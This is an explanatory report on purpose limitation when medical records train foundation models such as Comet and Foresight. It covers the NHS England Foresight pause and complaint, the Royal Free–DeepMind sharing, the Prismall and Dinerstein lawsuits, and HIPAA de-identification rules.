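# Purpose limitation when consented medical data is used to train general-purpose foundation models

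## Consent, purpose and what training does to a medical record

Under purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data must state at the start what the data is for, and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. In medicine the stated purpose is usually the patient's own treatment or a research study. Hospitals, universities and companies now also use medical records to train foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is general-purpose when nobody has fixed a single task for it in advance. Data that a patient gave for treatment or a study can therefore help train a model that is later used for many unrelated purposes.

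Purpose limitation predates foundation models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) find a version of it in the US Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973. The principle responds to the worry that once somebody has stored data, they could in theory use it repeatedly for any purpose.

### What a patient agrees to

A hospital in England treats Ruth, an invented patient, for depression. She agrees to be examined, to talk and to take a drug. Her psychiatrist writes notes so that the next clinician knows what happened, and nobody mentions research. Any other use of those notes is secondary use, which *Secondary Use of Personal Health Data* (Becker, Chokoshvili and colleagues, 2023) defines broadly as any use beyond the scope for which the data were first collected.

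Some months later, a university team asks Ruth to join a study of why depression comes back and to let the team read her notes. Her consent form names only that study, and consent of this kind covers only the study named. In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally supported research on people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) sets out what researchers there must explain, including the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits.

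Broad consent is agreement to an area of research. US regulators added it to the Common Rule in 2017. Before that, a team with a question the original consent form did not cover had to contact participants again for consent, get a waiver from an ethics board, or remove the identifiers. A broad consent form must describe in general terms the types of research, the data, any sharing, and the types of institution that might do the work. An ethics board then checks that each later study fits the description. "Research into mental illness" would plainly cover a second depression study, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model that can also forecast kidney disease or emergency visits. The board would have to decide based on wording written with other uses in mind.

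Even Ruth's signature has less legal effect than she probably thinks. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research in England, distinguishes consent to take part in a study from consent as the legal basis for using the data. Universities and NHS bodies normally rely on a "task in the public interest" as their legal basis, whatever the participant has signed. According to NHS guidance for technology developers, the HRA and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), strongly recommend against using consent as the legal basis for health research. One practical reason is that if a participant withdrew consent, the researchers would have no legal basis left.

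A patient's signed consent still matters for a doctor's separate duty of confidentiality. But regulations from 2002 allow the authorities in England and Wales to set that duty aside, and the group that advises the Health Research Authority on such requests looks for safeguards such as a notice to patients and a chance to opt out. France and Germany go further. According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, the law in both countries requires public health insurers to supply anonymised patient records for research.

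For many patients, then, the promise about how their data will be used is a public notice. In England, the NHS's *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* lets people opt out of the use of their confidential patient information for anything apart from their direct care, "unless an exemption applies". During the pandemic, an NHS notice added an exemption under which Covid-19 research might use a person's information even if they had opted out. Hounslow Council's *Opt out of sharing your information for research and planning* adds that most research and planning uses anonymised data and does not need confidential patient information. By that account, the opt-out does not apply to most research. When data is shared this way, there is no consent form, so a later use can be checked only against the wording of a web page that the patient may never have seen.

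### When a new purpose is compatible

A new purpose can be compatible with the original one without being identical to it. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* gives an example of an incompatible purpose, in which a GP shares the patient list with a spouse who runs a travel agency so that the agency can offer holiday deals to patients who need to recuperate. In less obvious cases, the organisation must weigh factors including how closely the purposes are linked, what the person would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect people.

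Under the ICO's rules, an organisation that collected data on the basis of consent must usually ask again before reusing it, with a few narrow exceptions. Data collected on another basis can be used for further research without a new request, as long as the research safeguards are in place. Given the advice on consent above, it is rather odd that the looser rule governs Ruth's notes even though she signed a form, because the university relies on its public task.

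### From record to weights

To train on a record, engineers first turn it into tokens, the small units that a model takes as input. In the standard workflow that *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes, demographic tokens come first, followed by tokens for test results, drugs and procedures in chronological order. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the US medical records company Epic with a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens. The diagnosis code for moderate recurrent depression, F33.1, becomes two tokens, "F33" and "1". The code for the antidepressant sertraline, N06AB06, becomes three. For blood tests, the engineers sorted all the results for each test from lowest to highest, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and kept only the group. Each blood test therefore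 becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the result's group. Other tokens mark the time between events.

Comet leaves out free text, which makes up most of a psychiatric record. In *Foresight*, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) used software to extract diseases, symptoms, drugs and findings from clinicians' notes, and made each one a token. One of their datasets held nearly 15 million documents on 27,929 people with serious mental illness in south London. The language models behind chatbots instead use words or fragments of words as tokens.

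Training then consists of guessing what comes next. The model receives the start of a patient's sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. A program compares this with the token that really did follow and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. For the first Foresight model, Kraljevic and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

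L = Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₋₂, …, w₀)

where the inner sum runs over the tokens w in one patient's timeline and the outer sum over all the patients i. Suppose the model gives sertraline a 5% chance after a history like Ruth's, and her psychiatrist did prescribe it. The adjustment pushes that 5% up a little, for her history and for others that resemble it.

Training on Ruth's record changed a very large number of the model's weights by tiny amounts, as did training on everyone else's. Her chart is therefore not stored in one place where someone could later find it and remove it. People who share a model copy its weights and can leave the records behind. According to Comet's published figures, its largest version has 1 billion weights and the dataset covers 118 million patients. That is fewer than ten weights per patient, while the average record runs to nearly 1,300 tokens, so the model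 cannot hold most of the records whole, though it could still hold some.

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a narrower task. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026) describe a real case close to Ruth's in *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*. They fine-tuned openly available language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on 500 discharge notes from a psychiatric unit in Taiwan to pick out when an illness began and how often the patient had been in hospital. The ethics board waived consent because the team worked from old records without identifying details. The team ran the models on its own hardware because it thought the notes were too sensitive for a cloud service.

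Fine-tuning of that sort has a purpose that one could write on a form. Pretraining lacks a purpose in that sense, because it only trains the model to predict the next token. To get a prediction from Comet, a user enters a patient's history, has the model generate several dozen possible futures, and counts how many contain the event of interest. The same procedure can predict a stroke within three years, a new diagnosis or the number of emergency visits next year. Waxler and colleagues tested the model on 78 tasks without training it for any of them, and it generally matched or beat models they had built separately for each task. They reasonably consider this the main attraction, but it also means that nobody had to decide what the model was for before it was trained on the records.

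Comet is still a health-specific foundation model. It takes in and produces coded medical events, and it cannot write a letter or discuss a film. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is trained on text of every kind and answers in words on nearly any subject. Some models are hybrids. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) fine-tuned general language models on patient histories to predict the next clinical event. The distinction affects how far the use of Ruth's data may move from its original purpose. A health-specific model at least stays within medical questions, although an employer or insurer may also want answers to those.

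### De-identified and anonymous data

The records behind Comet and the notes from Taiwan were de-identified, meaning that names and other direct identifiers had been removed. US health privacy law allows two methods, which the health department (HHS) calls expert determination and safe harbor in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains that the first requires a qualified expert to find that the risk of identification is very small. The second requires the hospital to remove 18 listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* quotes the department as saying that the risk after de-identification is "very small" but "not zero".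 Even so, the privacy rule places no restriction on the data from then on.

The Common Rule similarly covers stored information only if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is, so it does not cover a genome sequence without a name attached. The Congressional Research Service notes the complaint that AI is making such material easier to trace back to people.

Anonymous data in the European sense has to meet a stricter test. It must not relate to an identified or identifiable person, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, adopted in July 2026. Sidley Austin's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset may be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. Ruth's notes without her name might be anonymous to a distant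 company with no realistic means of tracing her, but they are personal data in the hospital that can match them to her chart.

This matters a great deal because European data protection law, including purpose limitation, does not cover anonymous data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write that anonymising data "breaks the purpose limitation" on it. A patient who reads in a notice that researchers use only anonymised data will probably be reassured, with good reason as far as her privacy goes, but once the data is anonymised, the promise about purpose no longer binds anyone.

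### Three ways a purpose can be lost

Suppose that the depression study ends and the university team passes Ruth's notes to colleagues who are pretraining a general clinical model.

**Training is itself a new use.** Ruth agreed to a study of depression, not to the building of a general model, and this matters even if the model never reveals anything about her and nobody ever uses it. The colleagues might reply that training only extracts statistical patterns from many records, as the depression study did, and that the law gives research wide latitude. That reply has some merit, but the study had a question that Ruth could consider before she signed, and the model has none. The notes from Taiwan are an easier case because the tool stayed close to psychiatric care, though nobody asked those patients either. US policy is unsettled. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed,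 as a question for policymakers, whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse identifiable data to develop AI. This loss at least happens at an identifiable time, and the university can prevent it by not sharing the notes.

**The model discloses the record.** Suppose Ruth's notes mention that her illness began after a fire at the bakery where she worked. A former colleague who knows about the fire types in her age, the town and the bakery, and the model continues with the next line of her notes, which concerns an overdose. Training makes the true continuation more likely, and an unusual opening has few other continuations. This is one reason Kraljevic and colleagues dropped every concept that occurred fewer than 100 times in a dataset. A model can also disclose information less directly, without reproducing any text from the notes. If an outsider can tell from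 the model's behaviour that Ruth's notes were in the training set, and everyone in the set had depression, the outsider has learned her diagnosis. Researchers can measure how often real models disclose records in this way.

**A model can be put to new uses even if it discloses nothing.** Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a hospital group that trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from patients' voices, with the patients' consent and to improve treatment. The group then sells the model, without leaking any records, to an insurance company that runs it on people who phone to apply for cover. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the weights may well be anonymous under European law, in which case data protection rules would not prevent the sale. The rules would apply again only when the insurer scores a caller, who can hardly refuse if she wants the policy. A model trained on Ruth's notes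 could be reused in the same way. Epic restricts its records database and the tools built on it to the health systems that contribute data, but that is a decision about access, and the weights would work just as well for somebody else.

This third loss may not wrong Ruth, because her secrets are safe and a published paper on speech and depression might help the insurer too. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that volunteers give data for a common good and may become less willing to if they cannot trust that it will be used only for the agreed purpose. They also argue that whoever holds a finished model can apply it to anyone. The second point seems stronger, because most of the people such a model could harm were never patients in the study.

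Ruth could not protect those people by withdrawing either, because a model trained on several thousand other patients' notes would score the caller in much the same way without hers.

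## Foresight: pandemic records used to train a model of 57 million patients

In June 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, paused a research project that had trained a foundation model called Foresight on the medical histories of about 57 million people. Some of the training data came from GPs (family doctors), and NHS England could share that data only for research on Covid-19. The researchers said that Foresight was Covid-19 research, but the doctors' union and the professional college for GPs were not convinced. The dispute was largely about whether training a general model can count as research on one disease.

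### GP data for Covid-19 only

The health secretary can direct NHS England to set up a system for collecting health information, and NHS England can then issue a notice requiring GP practices to supply it. The health secretary gave directions of this kind for Covid-19 in 2020. NHS England could share the GP data it collected under these directions only for Covid-19 research, according to *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, a paper for its board (Gray, 2026).

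medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) describes the dataset as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England, except those who had registered an opt-out with their practice. medConfidential campaigns on the confidentiality of medical records and is a party to the dispute, having later complained to the regulator about Foresight. Nobody asked the patients for consent. Ruth would be in the dataset because she had a GP, and her practice had no choice about supplying her record. But the government had, on the patients' behalf, limited the purposes their records could be used for.

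Opting out gave only partial protection. Patients who registered an objection with their GP practice kept their GP records out of the pandemic dataset. ZME Science reported that the objection did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries, which also went into Foresight. NHS England did not apply the separate national opt-out, because of the pandemic exemption. medConfidential accepts that the exemption was legitimate for pandemic research, but points out that it would not have covered Foresight if Foresight was not pandemic research.

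Researchers reached the data through an umbrella project. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that calls itself the national institute for health data science, started it in 2020 to study cardiovascular disease and Covid-19. By 2025 its title covered how health conditions in general affect Covid-19 and vice versa. HDR UK ran the project through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, with 16 universities as data controllers, the organisations legally responsible for deciding how and why to use the data. According to medConfidential, a board at HDR UK, rather than NHS England, reviewed each new study under the umbrella. The board's published rules let it approve a proposal, with or without conditions, or reject it, on average within a month. Foresight joined the umbrella in 2023.

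### The model

Kraljevic and colleagues built the first Foresight largely from free text, including notes that King's College Hospital in London accumulated between 1999 and early 2021. The national version applied the same idea to much less detailed records, which had codes for medical events but no notes. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023, or about 175 events per person. Published counts vary. *Foresight-SDE*, an earlier poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while slides by Ellershaw give 57 million patients and about 8 billion events.

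The researchers used the architecture of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, but started Foresight's 243 million weights, about four per patient, at random values. They trained the model only on patient timelines, so, like Comet, it cannot hold a conversation. Training took four days on eight graphics chips.

Like Comet, Foresight was trained to predict the next event in each patient's history. According to Ellershaw's slides, the finished model can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. Covid-19 appears in the training only as some of the 40,000 codes and as part of what happened to people in those years.

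Covid-19 mattered more at the testing stage. The researchers planned to forecast patients' risk of about 1,500 diseases during 2023 and in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection. They would check whether events that the model rated at, say, 10% happened about a tenth of the time, and whether it performed equally well for different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. For comparison, they chose a much simpler statistical method that uses the codes in a record but ignores their order.

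All the work took place in NHS England's secure data environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse records but can take out only results that have been checked. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power, and NHS England says neither had access to the data or the model. No company received the records, whereas the Royal Free hospital trust had given patient records to DeepMind.

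### The announcement and the pause

The researchers announced Foresight publicly on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) presents the model as a way to predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough to prevent some of them. It mentions twice that the data or the model was for Covid-19 research, the second time in a sentence about how the researchers might widen the scope. medConfidential alleges that the organisations involved edited their web pages to stress Covid-19 after the criticism started.

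A GP reading the announcement might not have realised that it concerned GP records, because the examples of data it gives are hospital admissions and vaccination rates. Pharmaphorum's trade article *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* was clearer and included GP visits in its list of the data.

On 29 May the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, recommending that it refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator, and pause the project in the meantime. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that their Covid-19 data was being used to train an AI model. RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was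 using the data "beyond its scope".

GPs had legal standing to say this as well as a professional interest, because each practice is the data controller for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Ali, who is training as a GP, also describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. If that happens, the people who raised concerns about Foresight would have less standing to object next time.

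NHS England's own papers support the GPs' claim that they did not know about Foresight. *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a group that advises NHS England on data requests, lists every earlier review of the umbrella project. A panel representing the GP profession had discussed the project only in June 2020 and July 2021, and Foresight began two years after the second discussion.

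NHS England thanked the committee and agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. According to medConfidential, it also ended HDR UK's power to approve studies under the umbrella, so new studies would go to the advisory group instead. The change was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the case study's description of the old approval process as "rigorous".

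### Was it Covid-19 research?

The researchers have a better case than the headlines suggested. A pandemic also harms people who never catch the virus, for instance when a hospital postpones heart operations, and studying those effects requires records about heart disease. Ellershaw's slides list predicting "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" as one of the aims, and the planned tests match that aim. The researchers also used the approval route open to them, which involved members of the public. NHS England was aware of the project by the launch, since the Science Media Centre lists NHS England's director of data access among the speakers at the press briefing.

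According to the slides, the data sharing agreement that covered the records also required Foresight and its predictions to stay in the secure environment. This addresses much of the worry that whoever holds a trained model can put it to any use, because nobody outside the environment could hold Foresight and anyone inside needed NHS England's permission. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, called protecting patients in such models an unsolved scientific problem and said that the models should remain under strict NHS control, as Foresight did.

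The dataset's scale may also benefit patients. Small datasets contain few people with any given rare disease and often too few from minority groups, so models trained on them may serve those patients badly. A dataset covering nearly everyone avoids this problem, at least in principle.

But the slides also list two aims that have little to do with Covid-19: to show that the NHS can use routine national data to train AI models at scale, and to stimulate debate on how the NHS should use its data. The applications Ellershaw and colleagues give are forecasting demand, predicting risk and simulating clinical trials, and their poster mentions Covid-19 only in the name of the research consortium. NHS England's case study includes taking the model beyond Covid-19 research as one of the next steps. The researchers were open about hoping for a wider scope, and that hope does not breach the existing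 limit, but it suggests that they saw Covid-19 partly as the condition on which they could get the data.

On 12 June 2025, shortly after the pause, NHS England's advisory group had to make this distinction for eight other studies waiting under the same umbrella. It supported four and declined to support four, so medConfidential is wrong to say that it rejected the majority. In each case, the group asked whether Covid-19 was central. It supported a study of how patients with an irregular heartbeat used health care before and after the pandemic. It also supported a study of stroke and dementia that involved building risk prediction models, although it wanted the study to concentrate on the Covid-19 aspects. It declined to support a study of statin prescriptions after strokes because Covid-19 was not central enough, and one of hospital use in the last year of life because its purpose was too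 broad.

Foresight was not among the eight. Its planned forecasts of what happens after a Covid-19 infection would probably have passed the group's test. The training looks much harder to justify, because the researchers could have dropped every Covid-19 question from the project and still produced the same weights. A study of hospital use in the last year of life is much narrower than a model that covers 40,000 types of event.

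A defender of the project could answer that the linked records were just as general as the model. They too could be used to study almost any disease, and nobody thinks that keeping them in one place breaks the Covid-19 limit, provided that researchers only use them to study Covid-19. Perhaps the same is true of a model kept in the same environment under the same agreement. This seems right, but it only defends a model that stays in that environment and is used only for Covid-19 research. Most of the benefits announced in May 2025 depended on doctors and planners using Foresight for general care.

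The advisory group raised a related concern about the eight studies, several of which would produce models. It advised that whoever controlled the data should know what people would use the models' outputs for after a project ended.

### The complaint to the regulator

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July 2025. Much of it is about process. NHS England tells the public that it lists data projects in a register, that its advisory group reviews them, and that a professional panel also looks at any request involving GP data. According to the complaint, none of this happened for Foresight. The register had one entry, for the umbrella project, and the public description of Foresight was on a website belonging to HDR UK's data science centre, where few patients would have thought to look.

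The complaint also addresses the claim by the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in the launch announcement that the data was anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code for each person, but the rest of the person's record stayed linked to that code. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times. The dates are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find her in the data and read everything else. The ICO's guidance treats this kind of data, called pseudonymised data, as personal data, so data protection law applied, including purpose limitation. Even if the data had been anonymous, the Covid-19 limit would still have bound NHS England, because it also came from the government's Directions.

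medConfidential argues that a 2020 approval for a Covid-19 project cannot cover training a foundation model from 2023 onwards. But it understood that the model was still in a locked folder in NHS England's environment, and it acknowledged that the researchers could have done the project safely by following the agreed process. On this view, the fault lay in how the decision was made, and Foresight might have been acceptable with proper review.

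Little of what followed was public. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session, but not what was said. In September someone made a freedom of information request for the correspondence between the regulator and NHS England, and ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of it.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision. The only available account of one comes from the losing side, in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on HDR UK and people who have worked there. The paper says the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not. That finding removed the basis of the complaint. The paper also says that the ICO accepted NHS England's position on whether this was Covid-19 research, and that NHS England had in turn accepted HDR UK's assurance.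 It adds that the ICO found HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules.

medConfidential disputes the finding about HDR UK, partly because the researchers later told people who wanted access to the data to write to an HDR UK address. A contact address is thin evidence of who was in charge. The rules that let HDR UK's board approve or reject studies are better evidence, and the complaint had already quoted them.

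If this account is accurate, no independent body examined whether training Foresight was a Covid-19 purpose, because the ICO relied on NHS England, which relied on the organisation whose project it was. The account may be unfair, and the ICO could correct it by publishing its reasons.

### The 2026 Directions

In February 2026 the health secretary issued new Directions on the pandemic GP data. Gray describes their effect. From 10 February NHS England has had a legal duty to set up a service that shares the data with approved studies for health research beyond Covid-19. It may share a participant's data only if one of two conditions holds:

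- the participant, or someone acting on the participant's behalf, has given explicit consent to sharing the data with that study for health research; or
- the participant lacks the capacity to consent, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes it lawful for the study to carry out research on or in relation to that person.

NHS England checks the studies' consent materials and audits how they obtained consent. An approved study may let outside researchers use the data only in a secure data environment. GP practices received a new notice on 11 February but did not need to act, because NHS England already held the records. In March three studies were seeking approval: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. None had yet received data through the service.

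medConfidential says that these Directions tore up the Covid-only promise. That is too strong, because the promise still holds for everyone who has not joined an approved study. It does have a point about those who have joined, since their practices supplied the data in the pandemic for one purpose and NHS England may now share it for another. Their explicit consent to the study is a reasonable answer, if the consent form made clear that GP records were included.

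The Directions change very little for Foresight. The project is not one of the three candidates, and it could not meet the consent condition for 57 million people. A future team might train a smaller model on the GP records of participants in an approved study, if the study's consent form and access rules allowed it. Gray's paper does not mention training models. The Directions are evidence against the view that the old limit was loose enough to allow general research, because the health secretary would not then have needed new Directions.

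The government had already begun formally widening the use of GP data. Pulse reported that in May 2025, the month of the Foresight announcement, NHS England wrote to practices about allowing research beyond Covid-19 on OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analysing GP records. Practices heard about that change in advance but say they did not hear about Foresight.

The Foresight case shows how a purpose limit works when patients have to rely on institutions to apply it. The limit was strong enough to stop a project that ministers supported, but it took effect late. The GPs' committee wrote three weeks after the public announcement, and by the time of the pause the researchers had already trained the model on the full dataset. Patients could hardly have objected sooner, because nobody had told them about the project. None of the 57 million people had individually consented to this research, so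 the case cannot show whether a consent form like Ruth's, for "a study of depression", could cover training a general model, or what would happen if a participant withdrew consent.

### The preprint and the project's status

The project's researchers posted a preprint in August 2026. In passages medConfidential quotes, they write that before NHS England paused their access, they had trained several versions of the model, generated predictions of direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes and begun to measure how accurate the predictions were. They had not yet asked to export the aggregate results from the secure environment, a step that requires a check for anything that might identify a patient.

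medConfidential concludes that there was no evidence behind the launch publicity. NHS England's case study does say that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and it is fair to ask how anyone outside the environment could have known. The same passage also counts in the researchers' favour, though. They had results that they presumably wanted to publish, and more than a year later those results were still inside. The controls on what could leave the environment seem to have worked better than the controls on what the researchers could do in it.

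The preprint also calls for open governance and for testing in real clinical settings before any regulator approves such a model. To test Foresight in ordinary care, the researchers would need wider permission than they had in 2025. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause.

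## Hospitals that passed patient data to technology companies

Foresight's training data never left NHS England's secure environment. Other health organisations have sent patient data to technology companies under contracts for care or research, and patients have sued over what the companies gained from it. The two best-known lawsuits ended without a judge deciding whether the companies had used the data properly, and a newer group of suits over recorded consultations has barely started.

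### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warns clinicians when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million people. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the sharing in April 2016 and reported that the records would show who had HIV, who had taken an overdose and who had had an abortion.

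DeepMind needed the patient records to test and run Streams, an app that applied a formula the NHS had already published. The formula compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with earlier results. The case involved no trained model, general-purpose or otherwise.

The trust argued that it had shared the records for direct care, for which English hospitals can normally rely on a patient's implied consent. There is some sense in loading everybody's records in advance, because almost anyone admitted to hospital can develop kidney injury and the formula needs their old blood tests. But DeepMind received the records in late 2015, and clinicians did not start using the app on the wards until early 2017. In between, the trust and DeepMind used real records to test whether the app was safe. Fiona Caldicott, who then advised the government on patient confidentiality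 as National Data Guardian, concluded that testing an app was not direct care and that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used for it.

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reached a similar view in July 2017. She found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by not telling patients enough and by not showing that testing an app required 1.6 million records. She did not fine the trust or make it stop using Streams. Instead, the trust promised to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful.

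Denham's findings were about fairness, the amount of data, patients' rights and the trust's control over its contractor. She did not find a breach of the Act's separate principle on purpose, although people often cite the case as an example of data collected for one purpose being used for another, and in substance it was. She made findings only against the trust because DeepMind was legally a processor, meaning a contractor that handles data on someone else's instructions.

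DeepMind said in 2016 that it would never link the patient data to Google accounts or services. Two years later it announced that the team behind its Streams app would move into Google, which required new contracts with the hospitals. Google later withdrew the app. None of this proves that Google misused the records, but a patient reassured in 2016 that DeepMind operated separately from its owner was relying on a company structure that the owner could change.

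### The Prismall claim

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people whose records the hospital had shared. He used a procedure that lets one person in England sue for everyone with the "same interest" in a claim, without asking them first. His lawyers dropped an initial data protection claim after the Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that each claimant under the Data Protection Act 1998 had to prove damage individually. They then sued for misuse of private information, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages for loss of control alone.

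Beyond the testing of Streams, he alleged that the contract let the companies use the records for more than direct care, and that the companies had used them to develop their general capabilities and so improve their commercial prospects. The second allegation is fairly close to the complaint patients now make about AI training. The companies denied wrongdoing, and no court examined the evidence for that allegation.

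The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The problem was procedural. To avoid examining 1.6 million medical histories, Prismall's lawyers had to describe a minimum claim that every member of the group could make. But some members might have visited the hospital only once and left a record with almost nothing private in it, and others might have spoken publicly about their illness. Whether each member had a reasonable expectation of privacy therefore depended on individual facts. The judges held that the claim could not succeed for every member, so it could not go ahead for the group.

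A smaller group, such as patients whose records showed an HIV diagnosis, might have had more in common. But its lawyers would have had to find those patients and fund a case in which each might win only a modest sum. Individuals can still sue after these decisions, but few will spend years suing Google over one hospital record.

### Dinerstein v. Google

Unlike the Royal Free, the University of Chicago shared records so that Google could train models. In 2017 the two organisations announced a research partnership to predict what would happen to hospital patients. The university sent several years of adult patients' records, without names but with visit dates and clinicians' free-text notes. In 2018 Google's researchers and their university colleagues published results from models trained on records from Chicago and a second hospital system to predict deaths in hospital, unplanned readmissions,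 long stays and final diagnoses. The research project had a set list of outcomes, so it was much narrower than Comet or Foresight, although the researchers promoted their ability to use one data format for all of the predictions.

Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019 on behalf of a proposed class of patients. He argued that the university had promised in its privacy notice not to sell medical information without written permission, and that Google could identify patients by comparing the dates of their visits with the location data it held from their phones. The contract prohibited Google from trying to identify anyone, and he did not allege that it had tried.

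Google had given the university a permanent licence to use the trained models for its own research in return for the records. The trial judge thought this licence could plausibly count as payment, which would mean the university had sold the data. But she dismissed the case in 2020 because Dinerstein had not shown the kind of financial loss that Illinois contract law requires.

In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not suffered a concrete injury, which a plaintiff must show to bring a case in a US federal court. Nobody had identified him from the records, and the possibility that Google might do so one day was too speculative to support a claim for damages. The judges also held that a breach of contract is not in itself an injury if it causes no harm. They therefore changed the basis of the dismissal to a lack of jurisdiction and did not decide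 whether the district judge was right about the contract.

For patients who object to training as such, this is the most discouraging of the decisions. Dinerstein complained largely that the university had used his record in a way he had not agreed to, and the court did not treat that as an injury without disclosure or financial loss. A state court could still take a broader view, because the federal standing rule does not bind state courts. The court also did not endorse what the university did.

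### What HIPAA allows

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US health privacy law. Its privacy rule limits what hospitals may do with records, but the limits weaken at each stage as records move from the consulting room to a company's training data.

Ruth's hospital may use her record for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking her. Operations include checking the quality of care, training staff and running the business. A study that mainly aims to produce generalisable knowledge counts as research, which normally requires Ruth's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The hospital can also remove her name and other direct identifiers, keep the dates, and release what HIPAA calls a limited data set under an agreement that binds the recipient to stated uses. The University of Chicago had a contract of this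 kind with Google.

If the hospital hires a company to transcribe Ruth's appointments, the company becomes a business associate under HIPAA. It must sign a contract that sets out how it may use her information. The hospital generally cannot authorise a use that HIPAA would forbid the hospital itself, though there are exceptions, including one for the company's own management and administration. It is uncertain whether the company can train its commercial product on identifiable records, because the privacy rule has no provision on AI training. The company could argue that a better transcription model improves the quality of the hospital's care, but that argument seems weak if it then sells the model to hundreds of other hospitals.

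The hospital can avoid this problem by de-identifying the data. The rule treats removing identifiers as part of the hospital's operations, so the hospital doesn't need Ruth's agreement, and it can let the company do the work if their contract allows it. The company can use either safe harbor or expert determination. The safe harbor list of identifiers includes voice prints and every date more precise than a year, so a recording of Ruth talking would be hard to de-identify this way, although a transcript would be easier. Datavant's *Where AI Meets Health Data Privacy* describes expert determination as often the preferred method because safe harbor is inflexible. Datavant sells services for sharing health data, so it has an interest in the more flexible method, but it acknowledges that the complexity of machine learning models makes the expert's assessment harder.

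If the company removes the names, places and dates, Ruth's story about the fire at the bakery contains nothing on the safe harbor list. The story could then stay in the transcript unless the company actually knew that somebody could recognise her from it, or an expert decided the risk was too high.

Since the privacy rule does not restrict de-identified data, the company may then sell the transcript or use it to build a different product or train a general-purpose model, subject only to its contract with the hospital and any other law. Companies openly reuse de-identified data. Microsoft reports that such data from Dragon Copilot, its assistant for clinicians, supports "AI model building" and product improvement. The medical testing company Tempus says in its *Policy Center* that drug companies use de-identified patient data and that its own scientists use it to build genomic models.

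There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. It protects Ruth's privacy better than using her full record would, and many patients would be glad for their data to improve a tool that saves doctors time. But if she agreed to a recording solely for her own notes, using it to improve the tool breaks that condition, even with her name removed.

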